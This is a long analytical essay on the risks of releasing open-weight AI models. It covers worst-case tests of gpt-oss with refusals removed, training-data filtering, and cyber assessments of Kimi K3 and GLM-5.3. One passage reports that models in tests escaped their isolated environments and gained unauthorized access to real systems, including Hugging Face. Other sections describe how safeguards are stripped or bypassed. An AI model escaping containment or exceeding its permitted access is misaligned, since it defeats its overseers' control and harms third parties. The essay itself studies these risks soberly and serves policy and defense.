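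Withholding language models would also leave other AI tools available. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* reports that 23 percent of the highest-performing specialized AI tools for biology have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5 percent of those are fully open source. Only 3 percent of 375 specialized tools have any safeguards. Most of these tools require more expertise than a chatbot does, but language models are making them easier to use.

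By late 2026 the best open-weight models had probably passed the general ability of Claude Opus 4, since they trailed the frontier by months and Opus 4 was a year and a half old. They may still have lagged behind it in biology, because a developer can leave biological material out of the training data. OpenAI tested one of its own open-weight models against the High threshold in August 2025, but there is little public evidence on the biological abilities of the strongest later models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, but NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers hacking. No similar biology assessment is publicly known, and neither are virology scores for the leading open-weight models of late 2026.

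By contrast, OpenAI devoted some 16 pages to biology when it released the closed GPT-6.2 that November, including tests in a simulated laboratory and predictions about unpublished experiments (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). Outsiders would not have to wait for Moonshot to do the same, because they can download an open-weight model and test it with its refusals removed. For Claude or ChatGPT, they need the developer to provide a version without refusals.

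## August 2025 to 2026: Testing the worst case and filtering out dangerous knowledge

A developer can also test an open-weight model with its refusals removed before deciding whether to release it. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, and used the results in its decision to release them. Other researchers tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, so that an attacker who removed its refusals would still get little dangerous information from it.

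### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported only how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead asked how capable an attacker could make gpt-oss, and whether the result would go beyond what people could already get. They altered the larger of the two gpt-oss models to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and did not release the altered versions.

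Wallace and colleagues assumed an expert attacker with good equipment and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is far stronger than the researchers who removed Llama 2's refusals for $200 in 2023. Wallace and colleagues left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that improves itself, because gpt-oss was not close to the threshold.

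OpenAI compared the altered model with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its High threshold in both areas. In biology, it also compared the altered model with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which represented what an attacker could already download.

| Tests | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
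| Biology, four tests by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on the other three | Generally the most capable, often by little; clearly better at laboratory troubleshooting |
| Biology, four tests by SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Hacking | Equal or worse on every test | No comparison |

Altering the model made a large difference in biology. On one set of questions about creating a biological threat, the original gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version did better than OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts. The altered version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

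The alteration barely improved the model's hacking. The original model had never refused a hacking test, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed a single exercise without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of a set of professional-level challenges. An attacker looking for flaws on their own computer might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on somebody else's system would probably attract attention.

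OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either area, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company also found that another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most biology tests. When the study appeared at a conference the next year, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) wrote that the results led them to believe the net new harm from the release "is limited".

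### The assumptions behind the release

On absolute risk, OpenAI argued that the altered model was below the threshold because it was no more capable than o3, which was itself below the threshold. On marginal risk, it argued that the release would add little to what open-weight models already made possible.

The argument about absolute risk depends on the judgment that o3 was safe. Less than three weeks before the study appeared, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High, partly because its earlier models were already close to the threshold. The altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, so it was close to the threshold too. The threshold also concerns how much a model helps novices, and no novices took part in these tests. Later evidence was more favorable to OpenAI. The laboratory trial that ran that summer gave novices the leading closed models and found no large effect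 on what they could do.

Wallace and colleagues also had to be at least as good at altering the model as a real attacker would be. They used OpenAI's best training methods, which few attackers could match, but acknowledged that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so they may not have reached the model's full capability. Attackers also have more time, and can apply a technique invented in 2027 to a model released in 2025. The study therefore estimated the worst case as of August 2025, and later techniques can only make the real worst case more severe.

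Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models but did not alter those models as they had altered gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them and probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. On the other hand, the reassuring finding that another model already scored "at or near" gpt-oss came from comparing the three models with the original gpt-oss, without web browsing. The altered gpt-oss generally outscored them. The hacking tests included no other open-weight models, so the study did not directly measure marginal risk in hacking.

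It is harder to say whether existing open-weight models are the right baseline. SecureBio had finished its tests before two of the three models came out, so a baseline like this can rise within weeks. Because small increases in risk add up, Wallace and colleagues recommended considering its absolute level too.

Wallace and colleagues had nevertheless given the comparison with existing technology more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little after releasing weights. The same fact could support the opposite conclusion, that absolute risk matters more when nobody can correct a mistake. In August 2025 both arguments favored release, so OpenAI did not have to choose between them, but it would if a model reached High after a rival had released an equally dangerous one. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress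 continued, and that developers would then need new ways to release models safely.

### Training a model without the knowledge

OpenAI had already tried to limit what gpt-oss knew by filtering hazardous material out of the training data and cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether the cut had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. They expected o4-mini to be better at biology once neither model refused, but the two did about equally well.

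A more thorough attempt, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), appeared the same month. It started from the observation that safety training usually leaves a model's knowledge in place. If the model never learned something, an attacker has to teach it, which should take much more work than removing refusals.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one on all the data and the others on filtered versions. The strict filter discarded every document containing at least two terms associated with dangerous biology, which removed between 8 and 10 percent of the documents. A milder filter passed some of these documents to a small AI classifier and kept those it labeled harmless. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

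To measure the models' knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format that never showed a model the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

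O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them on the missing subject. The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much training as the best safeguards that developers add after training could withstand. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not give them the missing knowledge.

The result may differ from OpenAI's because of how much each team removed. A model trained on half as many biology texts can still learn most of their content, especially if the texts repeat one another. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on the subject and accepted losing many harmless documents. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two teams also used very different models and tests.

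### Safeguards added after training

Filtering has to happen before or during training, so a developer that discovers a problem in a finished model would have to start again. It would be much cheaper to remove the knowledge from the finished model, which researchers call unlearning, or to make the model's safeguards resistant to tampering. But these methods have a poor record. O'Brien and colleagues cite a series of studies in which a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, undid them.

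One of the better methods, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up. It worked about as well as filtering on models that nobody had tampered with, but it quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues trained the model on ordinary encyclopedia text. Refusals had shown the same weakness in 2023. The likely reason is that methods applied late change how a model uses its knowledge without removing much of it.

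The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls data filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release" and lists reliable unlearning among the unsolved research problems.

### The limits of filtering

A very weak safeguard can still be weak after a tenfold improvement. The longest attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost less than $140 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues noted that anyone able to run a hundred steps of training could run thousands more at little extra cost. They thought good training material would be harder to get. The harmless substitute they used, together with its test questions, had cost its makers over $200,000, and collecting dangerous material would require rarer expertise. It is unknown how much dangerous material an attacker would need.

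Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that the user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. The researchers argued that the model adds little in this case, because anyone who can find the passage can read it. This is true of an expert, but a beginner may need the passage explained, and a filtered model might still be able to do that. Circuit breaking did stop models from using such passages, which is a reason to combine it with filtering, but no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

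The models were also small and performed much worse than other open-weight models of their size, and the researchers had not turned them into chatbots. Multiple-choice questions cannot show whether a filtered model could still help someone plan or troubleshoot an experiment.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models on documents containing false biology. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspected that the documents had made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

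Filtering also doesn't work on every kind of harm. Other teams removed toxic text from training data and sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs specific facts to help with a weapon, which come from a small share of its training documents. Being rude or willing to obey a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn these tendencies from almost anywhere in its training data.

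### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI applied the same idea to hacking in a model about 400 times larger. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, from October 2026, describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. According to Maier (2026), who summarizes the company's findings in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its training continued. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both from the version it planned to release, but kept the general programming tasks.

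The company then tested the model on real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux operating system. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Moonshot released it | 81.0% |
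| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts reduced K3.1 Pro's gain over its predecessor by about a sixth, from 57.2 to 47.7 points, although they doubled the share of tasks it failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. An attacker with several flaws to choose from would hardly notice the difference.

Moonshot said it aimed to keep the release from extending what freely available models could do in hacking, a more modest goal than making the model harmless. By its own figures it narrowly succeeded, since K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's model by 4.8 points but instead trailed it by 4.7. The company also said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is a weaker defense, because the developer of a closed model with the same score can still monitor use and ban accounts.

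Moonshot also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Removing the security data presumably makes the model less useful to defenders too.

The 81 percent score also applies only to the model as Moonshot released it. The same model scored 90.5 percent with the security data included, so someone who trained the released model on similar material could probably recover at least part of the difference. Moonshot filtered the data only late in training, after K3 had already learned from earlier stages, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning.

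### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Dangerous biology depends heavily on specific facts about particular organisms. Those facts appear in a small share of all text, and most chatbot users never need them. A developer can leave much of this material out of the training data and still have a good general model, although it will be less useful to some biologists.

Hacking overlaps much more with ordinary work. To repair a program, a programmer has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does and notice where it could go wrong, and an attacker does the same. A developer could remove every document about attacks from the training data and still teach the model most of this skill through ordinary programming. Removing the programming material as well would ruin the product. The failures that Wallace and colleagues saw in gpt-oss support this view. If a model fails at hacking because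 it gives up too soon or handles its tools badly, training it to program better will also improve its hacking.

Hackers can also supply much of the information a model needs. In Moonshot's test, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint. Filtering failed even for biology under similar conditions, when O'Brien and colleagues gave their models the relevant passage. A model can also test an attack on a copy of the software, get the result within seconds and try again, whereas in biology somebody has to run a laboratory experiment and wait for the result.

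The distinction may become less sharp as models get better at searching the scientific literature and reasoning about what they find, because they may then rely less on what they learned in training. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from data that a filter correctly considers harmless. They also ask whether filtering can limit abilities, such as offensive hacking, that are closely tied to useful ones.

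### Why release standards remain unsettled

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. They accept that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic goal is to make that training burdensome. Even for biology, they can't say how well filtering will work on the next model. Larger models may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, and filters must work in many languages. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long, expensive training run. Methods are hard to compare because developers seldom publish how much data they removed.

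Casper and colleagues contrast gpt-oss with GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI updated in April 2025. After outsiders found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not withdraw gpt-oss in the same way, and people were downloading the larger version of that model more than three million times a month.

There is still no agreed test that an open-weight model has to pass before release. OpenAI and Moonshot both published a reason for thinking their releases acceptable, but they had asked different questions:

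| | OpenAI, gpt-oss | Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Biology and hacking | Hacking |
| Version behind the main result | One that OpenAI had altered to be as dangerous as possible | The one for release |
| Comparison | A closed model below OpenAI's threshold, and existing open-weight models | Closed models already public for at least three months, and existing open-weight models |

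A model that was dangerous in absolute terms could pass Moonshot's test if closed models had been ahead of it for long enough, but OpenAI's threshold might rule it out.

In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the social enterprise Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, found no consensus on how to manage the risks of such models. They wrote that nobody had yet set risk thresholds specifically for them. They recommended that open-weight developers act at a lower level of measured ability than closed-model developers, because monitoring and account bans cannot make up for a mistake once an open-weight model is released.

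How much lower the limit should be depends on which version of the model the developer tests. Suppose a score of 60 on some test marks a dangerous model, and outsiders can raise a released model's score by 15 points. A developer that tests only the version for release should set its limit at 45. One that tests an altered version can set it closer to 60, leaving room only for improvements its testers missed. The adjustment also varies by subject, since altering gpt-oss helped it greatly in biology and hardly at all in hacking. It will probably change as attackers' methods improve, but a developer has to choose a limit before releasing the weights.

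## 2026: Open-weight models come within months of the frontier in hacking

Developers had to make that choice first for hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is a working attack that takes advantage of a software flaw. Anthropic gave the model only to trusted defenders, through a program called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), says the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. But keeping a model closed protects people only until someone openly releases a similar one.

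Some observers thought that protection was already running out. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could limit such abilities to well-meaning users. Whether it was right to give up on such limits depended on how far behind the open models were, which two government institutes measured that summer.

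### What the hacking tests measure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, relied mainly on three tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Short skill tasks | Solve 70 separate problems, from ones for technical people new to security to ones for experts with over ten years' experience | Combining skills into a whole attack |
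| ExploitBench | Build the most powerful exploit it can for each of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser | Discovering the flaw and finding victims |
| "The Last Ones" | Work through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines | Getting into the network, and any defenders once inside |

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which gives partial credit. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), each flaw has 16 milestones, the highest of which amount to taking over the target, and the score is the share of milestones a model reaches. A model could score 32 percent by reaching about five milestones on every flaw or, much more dangerously, by fully exploiting about a third of the flaws and reaching no milestones on the rest.

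"The Last Ones" comes closest to a real attack, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. But the network has no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. The designers also made sure a route to the end exists, which an attacker on a real network can't count on. A model that succeeds on this test could therefore probably attack a small, badly defended company, but its success is much weaker evidence that it could attack a bank.

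In all three tests the model works alone, without help from a skilled hacker. This matters less than it did in biology, where a person had to carry out the model's advice in a laboratory. A model that can use a computer can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, so these tests are better evidence about hacking than virology questions are about biological weapons, though they still do not measure marginal risk.

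### Four to seven months

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results for two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI measured their lag behind the frontier by comparing their release dates with those of closed models that had performed about as well.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

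That range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier of hacking. AISI gave the network results less weight because it had fewer networks than short tasks, and because it couldn't tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The evidence that the gap had narrowed is therefore strong for individual skills but weaker for whole attacks.

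A gap of months can also mean a large gap in ability. On ExploitBench, CAISI measured 21.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview. AISI's comparison covered closed models only through February, and in April Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever observed. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

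The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, the costs were:

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One full-length run on the simulated network | About $85 (Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) or $1.19 (V4-Pro) |
| One short task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| One short task that both models always solved | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (V4-Pro) |

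An attacker could make about 71 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. As with gpt-oss, cheap runs are more useful against a copy of a program than against a live network. They also help defenders, since an organization checking a million lines of old code has to pay for every line.

AISI acknowledged that it had made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It has less obvious reason than a company that sells models to exaggerate in either direction, and some of its safety research depends on open weights.

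### Kimi K3

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available through its own service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. AISI and CAISI tested the model in between and published a joint assessment on July 23, when nobody outside Moonshot could yet download it. They had time for only a selection of tests, and CAISI's estimate of K3's overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone. NIST gives these results:

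| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws exploited to the highest level, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten runs | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, up from the 21.4 percent CAISI had published two weeks earlier, so a difference of two or three points between models on this test does not mean much. The American models' lead is far too large for such variation to explain. K3 made progress on many flaws but never turned one into a complete takeover.

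K3's single complete attack is harder to interpret, because one success in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. If the rate were 10 percent and each run were independent, somebody who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The success does show that a model anyone would soon be able to download could complete an attack that only a few closed models had completed.

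The comparison also understates K3's usefulness to a criminal. The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests. A criminal therefore has to choose between a stronger model whose developer may block or report him and a weaker model without that risk.

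CAISI is part of the US government, and its charts compare American models with Chinese ones. It suits the government to find that Chinese models are behind or that they are dangerous. The K3 assessment contained some of both findings, but AISI shared responsibility for it, and other researchers could check most of the results on ExploitBench, which is public.

### GLM-5.3

Three weeks after the K3 assessment, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model that was considerably better at hacking. The company had made it by training GLM-5.2 further, without changing the architecture, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Z.ai had deliberately included exercises in finding security flaws, but the model's ability to exploit flaws grew more than the company had intended. Its ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent.

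GLM-5.2's weights had been public for two months by then, so outsiders already had the starting point for this improvement. Few could have repeated Z.ai's training, which used a large collection of automatically generated practice environments. But the case shows how much hacking ability further training can add to a released model, and so how quickly an assessment of it can become outdated.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai said it would hold back the new model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model for finding and exploiting flaws, under controlled conditions. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI, which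 later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, thought this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

The two-week delay was much shorter than the nine months OpenAI spent releasing GPT-2. Two weeks is enough to find obvious problems and warn a few partners, but organizations often take longer to install an update. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. Critics repeated the objection that people who download a model can get around such safeguards, and Z.ai conceded that it would have no control over how people modified or used GLM-5.3. In response to the release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with such hacking skills.

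GLM-5.3's weights came out around the end of August. CAISI published an assessment on September 17 that called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Anthropic published its own assessment twelve days later. Fasano and colleagues counted 50 working exploits in 410 attempts by GLM-5.3, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, the difference could easily be luck. By this measure, GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for the public less than six months earlier.

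Anthropic's success rate of 12 percent is consistent with Z.ai's score of 54.4 percent because the two companies scored results differently. Anthropic counted only working exploits. According to Z.ai's model card, *glm 5.3*, the company gave partial credit and, for each flaw, combined everything the model had achieved over several tries. On Z.ai's measure, GLM-5.3 was still well behind the newer Claude Mythos 5, which scored 78 percent, so it had caught up with the frontier as of April but not as of August.

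Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they accepted that defenders could benefit as well. These rates matter mostly for people who use GLM-5.3 through somebody else's service, since users can strip the refusals from a downloaded copy. CAISI had found in July that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but never refused to work on an exploit.

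Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains if customers and governments come to see open ones as dangerous. Lawfare, citing Axios, reported an anonymous source's claim that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby the Trump administration every three to five months to ban open-weight models. The source, described as close to the administration, did not single out Anthropic, but readers still have good reason to want independent confirmation. Z.ai offers its model for security work and also benefits from a high hacking score, so its figures don't provide that confirmation.

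Other testers confirmed the main point. The AI security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Testers in three countries now broadly agree on the model's ability, which is much better established than its effect on the world.

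The size of the remaining gap depends on the measure. By Anthropic's count, GLM-5.3 was close to a model from April, which would mean a gap of four to five months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from the research organization Epoch AI that combines several hacking tests, and found that GLM-5.3 matched closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. The two estimates come from different tests, so they don't show whether the gap was growing or shrinking. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November with some of its hacking skill filtered out, and that model may have been stronger than GLM-5.3.

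### The defenders' preparation window

AISI describes the gap as preparation time. If a closed model gains an ability in April and an open-weight model matches it in August, defenders with access to the closed model have four months to find and fix flaws before attackers can use an equivalent that nobody monitors. NTIA had wanted to use the same interval, its "policymaking runway", to decide whether restrictions were necessary, but defenders can start patching without waiting for that decision.

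Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula from 2019 shows what a head start is worth. With ten flaws, of which attackers and defenders each find five, the attackers keep an average of 2.5. If defenders get the better tool first and find eight before the attackers find their five, the average falls to

5 × (10 − 8) / 10 = 1.

That calculation assumes that a flaw is gone as soon as a defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write a repair, publish it and get it to users, and attackers can use the published repair to locate the flaw. Suppose users have received repairs for four of the eight flaws in the example, while repairs for the other four are public but haven't reached them yet. If attackers can exploit those four, they have an average of five usable flaws instead of one, the same as if the defenders had done nothing. This advantage ends when the updates arrive, but new repairs keep coming out,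 and each can expose another flaw.

Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, using only information that was public when each version came out. Each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The exploits could have stolen files and saved passwords from a user who merely visited a malicious web page. No provider's safeguards interrupted the work.

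The $1,000 does not include preparation. The team spent over $100,000 on the Firefox research, and most attackers would have to make some such investment before reaching the lower price. They would also need to get victims to visit the page. An attempt on Google Chrome, which also cost around $100,000, failed. Ament and colleagues did not consider this strong evidence that Chrome was safe, because better instructions or a better model might have succeeded. They told Mozilla, which makes Firefox, about a flaw that the latest exploits depended on, and Mozilla fixed it on October 27.

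The experiment is good evidence that defenders have less time than the gap between models suggests. A lead of several months helps them find old flaws, but each repair they publish starts a new race with attackers that may last only days. Ament and colleagues recommended that developers deliver repairs faster and keep them private until then. Both browsers had already moved to weekly updates, but the model needed less than two days. The researchers did not say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

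Access to the head start is also uneven. Anthropic and OpenAI require organizations to register before using their most capable models for security work, and Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing. Z.ai argued that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should have advanced tools too. It offered to scan free-software maintainers' projects. By its own count, its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, though finding a flaw is only the first step toward repairing it. Attackers can exploit a neglected program wherever people use it, so defenders as a whole are safer if its maintainers can also use a capable model.

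### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented intrusion by AI models that summer happened during a test of closed models, with no criminal involved. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape their isolated environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts that the models then reached the working systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models.

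Anthropic reviewed its records and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during tests. It later found a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an outside partner had built all four tests. The partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet.

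Closed weights did not prevent any of these intrusions, because the developers and their partners had failed to contain their own tests. Such failures belong in the realistic baseline that Kapoor and colleagues asked for. But the cases provide little evidence about misuse by outsiders, because the models ran without the safeguards that customers encounter and no customer had asked for an attack.

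The investigation at Hugging Face gave supporters of openness a more direct argument. According to Axios, Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach after the safeguards on leading American models kept them from helping. This is plausible because attackers and defenders make very similar requests, but it rests on the word of a company that depends on the popularity of open models. The account also leaves unclear how much GLM-5.2 contributed and whether registering for the closed developers' security programs would have solved the problem, though a company in the middle of an emergency may not have time to apply.

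When a closed model's safeguards wrongly block a defender, the attacker gains time, and tests of misuse do not measure this harm. Defenders can avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on their own machines. But Hugging Face used a weaker model than GLM-5.3, so the case is a better argument for having some capable open-weight models than for releasing every new one.

### Lambert's argument and the October vulnerabilities

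Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued in early October that the damage critics feared from an open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview had not become visible since August. GLM-5.3 had reached that level, he wrote, but more than a month after the release of its weights there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He also argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have caused more security incidents, but by speeding up an existing trend rather than creating a new kind of danger.

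Lambert regarded the critics' warnings as a testable prediction, and he expected it to prove wrong. As examples of such warnings, he later cited podcast host Rob Wiblin's statement in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster", and Anthropic's statement that the fallout from such abilities spreading "could be severe".

His argument about April leaves out the head start that defenders had. Between April and the end of August, they used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws. If little happened after the release of GLM-5.3, one possible reason is that defenders had already fixed the most dangerous flaws, and they would not have had time to do so if Mythos had leaked at the start. The quiet year after GPT-2 was ambiguous in the same way. It is unclear how many of the 10,000 flaws had been fixed by August, so the head start may be only part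 of the explanation.

A month was also a short time to wait for evidence, because attackers need time to learn a new tool and victims may not notice an intrusion for months. Lambert's observation was evidence against the immediate catastrophe that some of the more dramatic warnings had implied, but it was hardly any evidence against a gradual rise in attacks.

Later in October, a wave of critical vulnerabilities became public, including the PHP2Shell flaws and others in GitLab, a service programmers use to store and share code. People began to speak of "Black October". In the October 25 podcast episode *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand were already asking whether they had been wrong about open models, and why security experts discussed the events so differently from AI experts.

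On October 30, Lambert (2026) published a fuller answer, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by his earlier post but was "nervous about it". He now expected an expensive and difficult change in how the whole industry maintains software, and he no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for that. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had spoken soberly of a new period of instability. But he still thought people would manage by fixing the most urgent problems, and he took reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

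He had changed his mind more about how much trouble to expect than about open models. The October disclosures fit that distinction, because a disclosure means somebody has found a flaw, and often that a fix exists or is on its way. A sudden increase in disclosures can mean that defenders, attackers, or both are using better tools. The news that hackers might have stolen billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance was about actual damage, but Lambert noted that the crypto industry has long had major thefts.

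Several events from these months came up in arguments about open models, although the evidence connecting them to such models varies greatly:

| Event | What is known | Connection with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, disclosed in July | OpenAI's own test models did it | None in the attack; GLM-5.2 helped in the investigation, by Hugging Face's account |
| Attack on Taiwan's government, reported in August | Researchers at the security firm Dream found that the attackers had used "open-source AI agents" | Possible |
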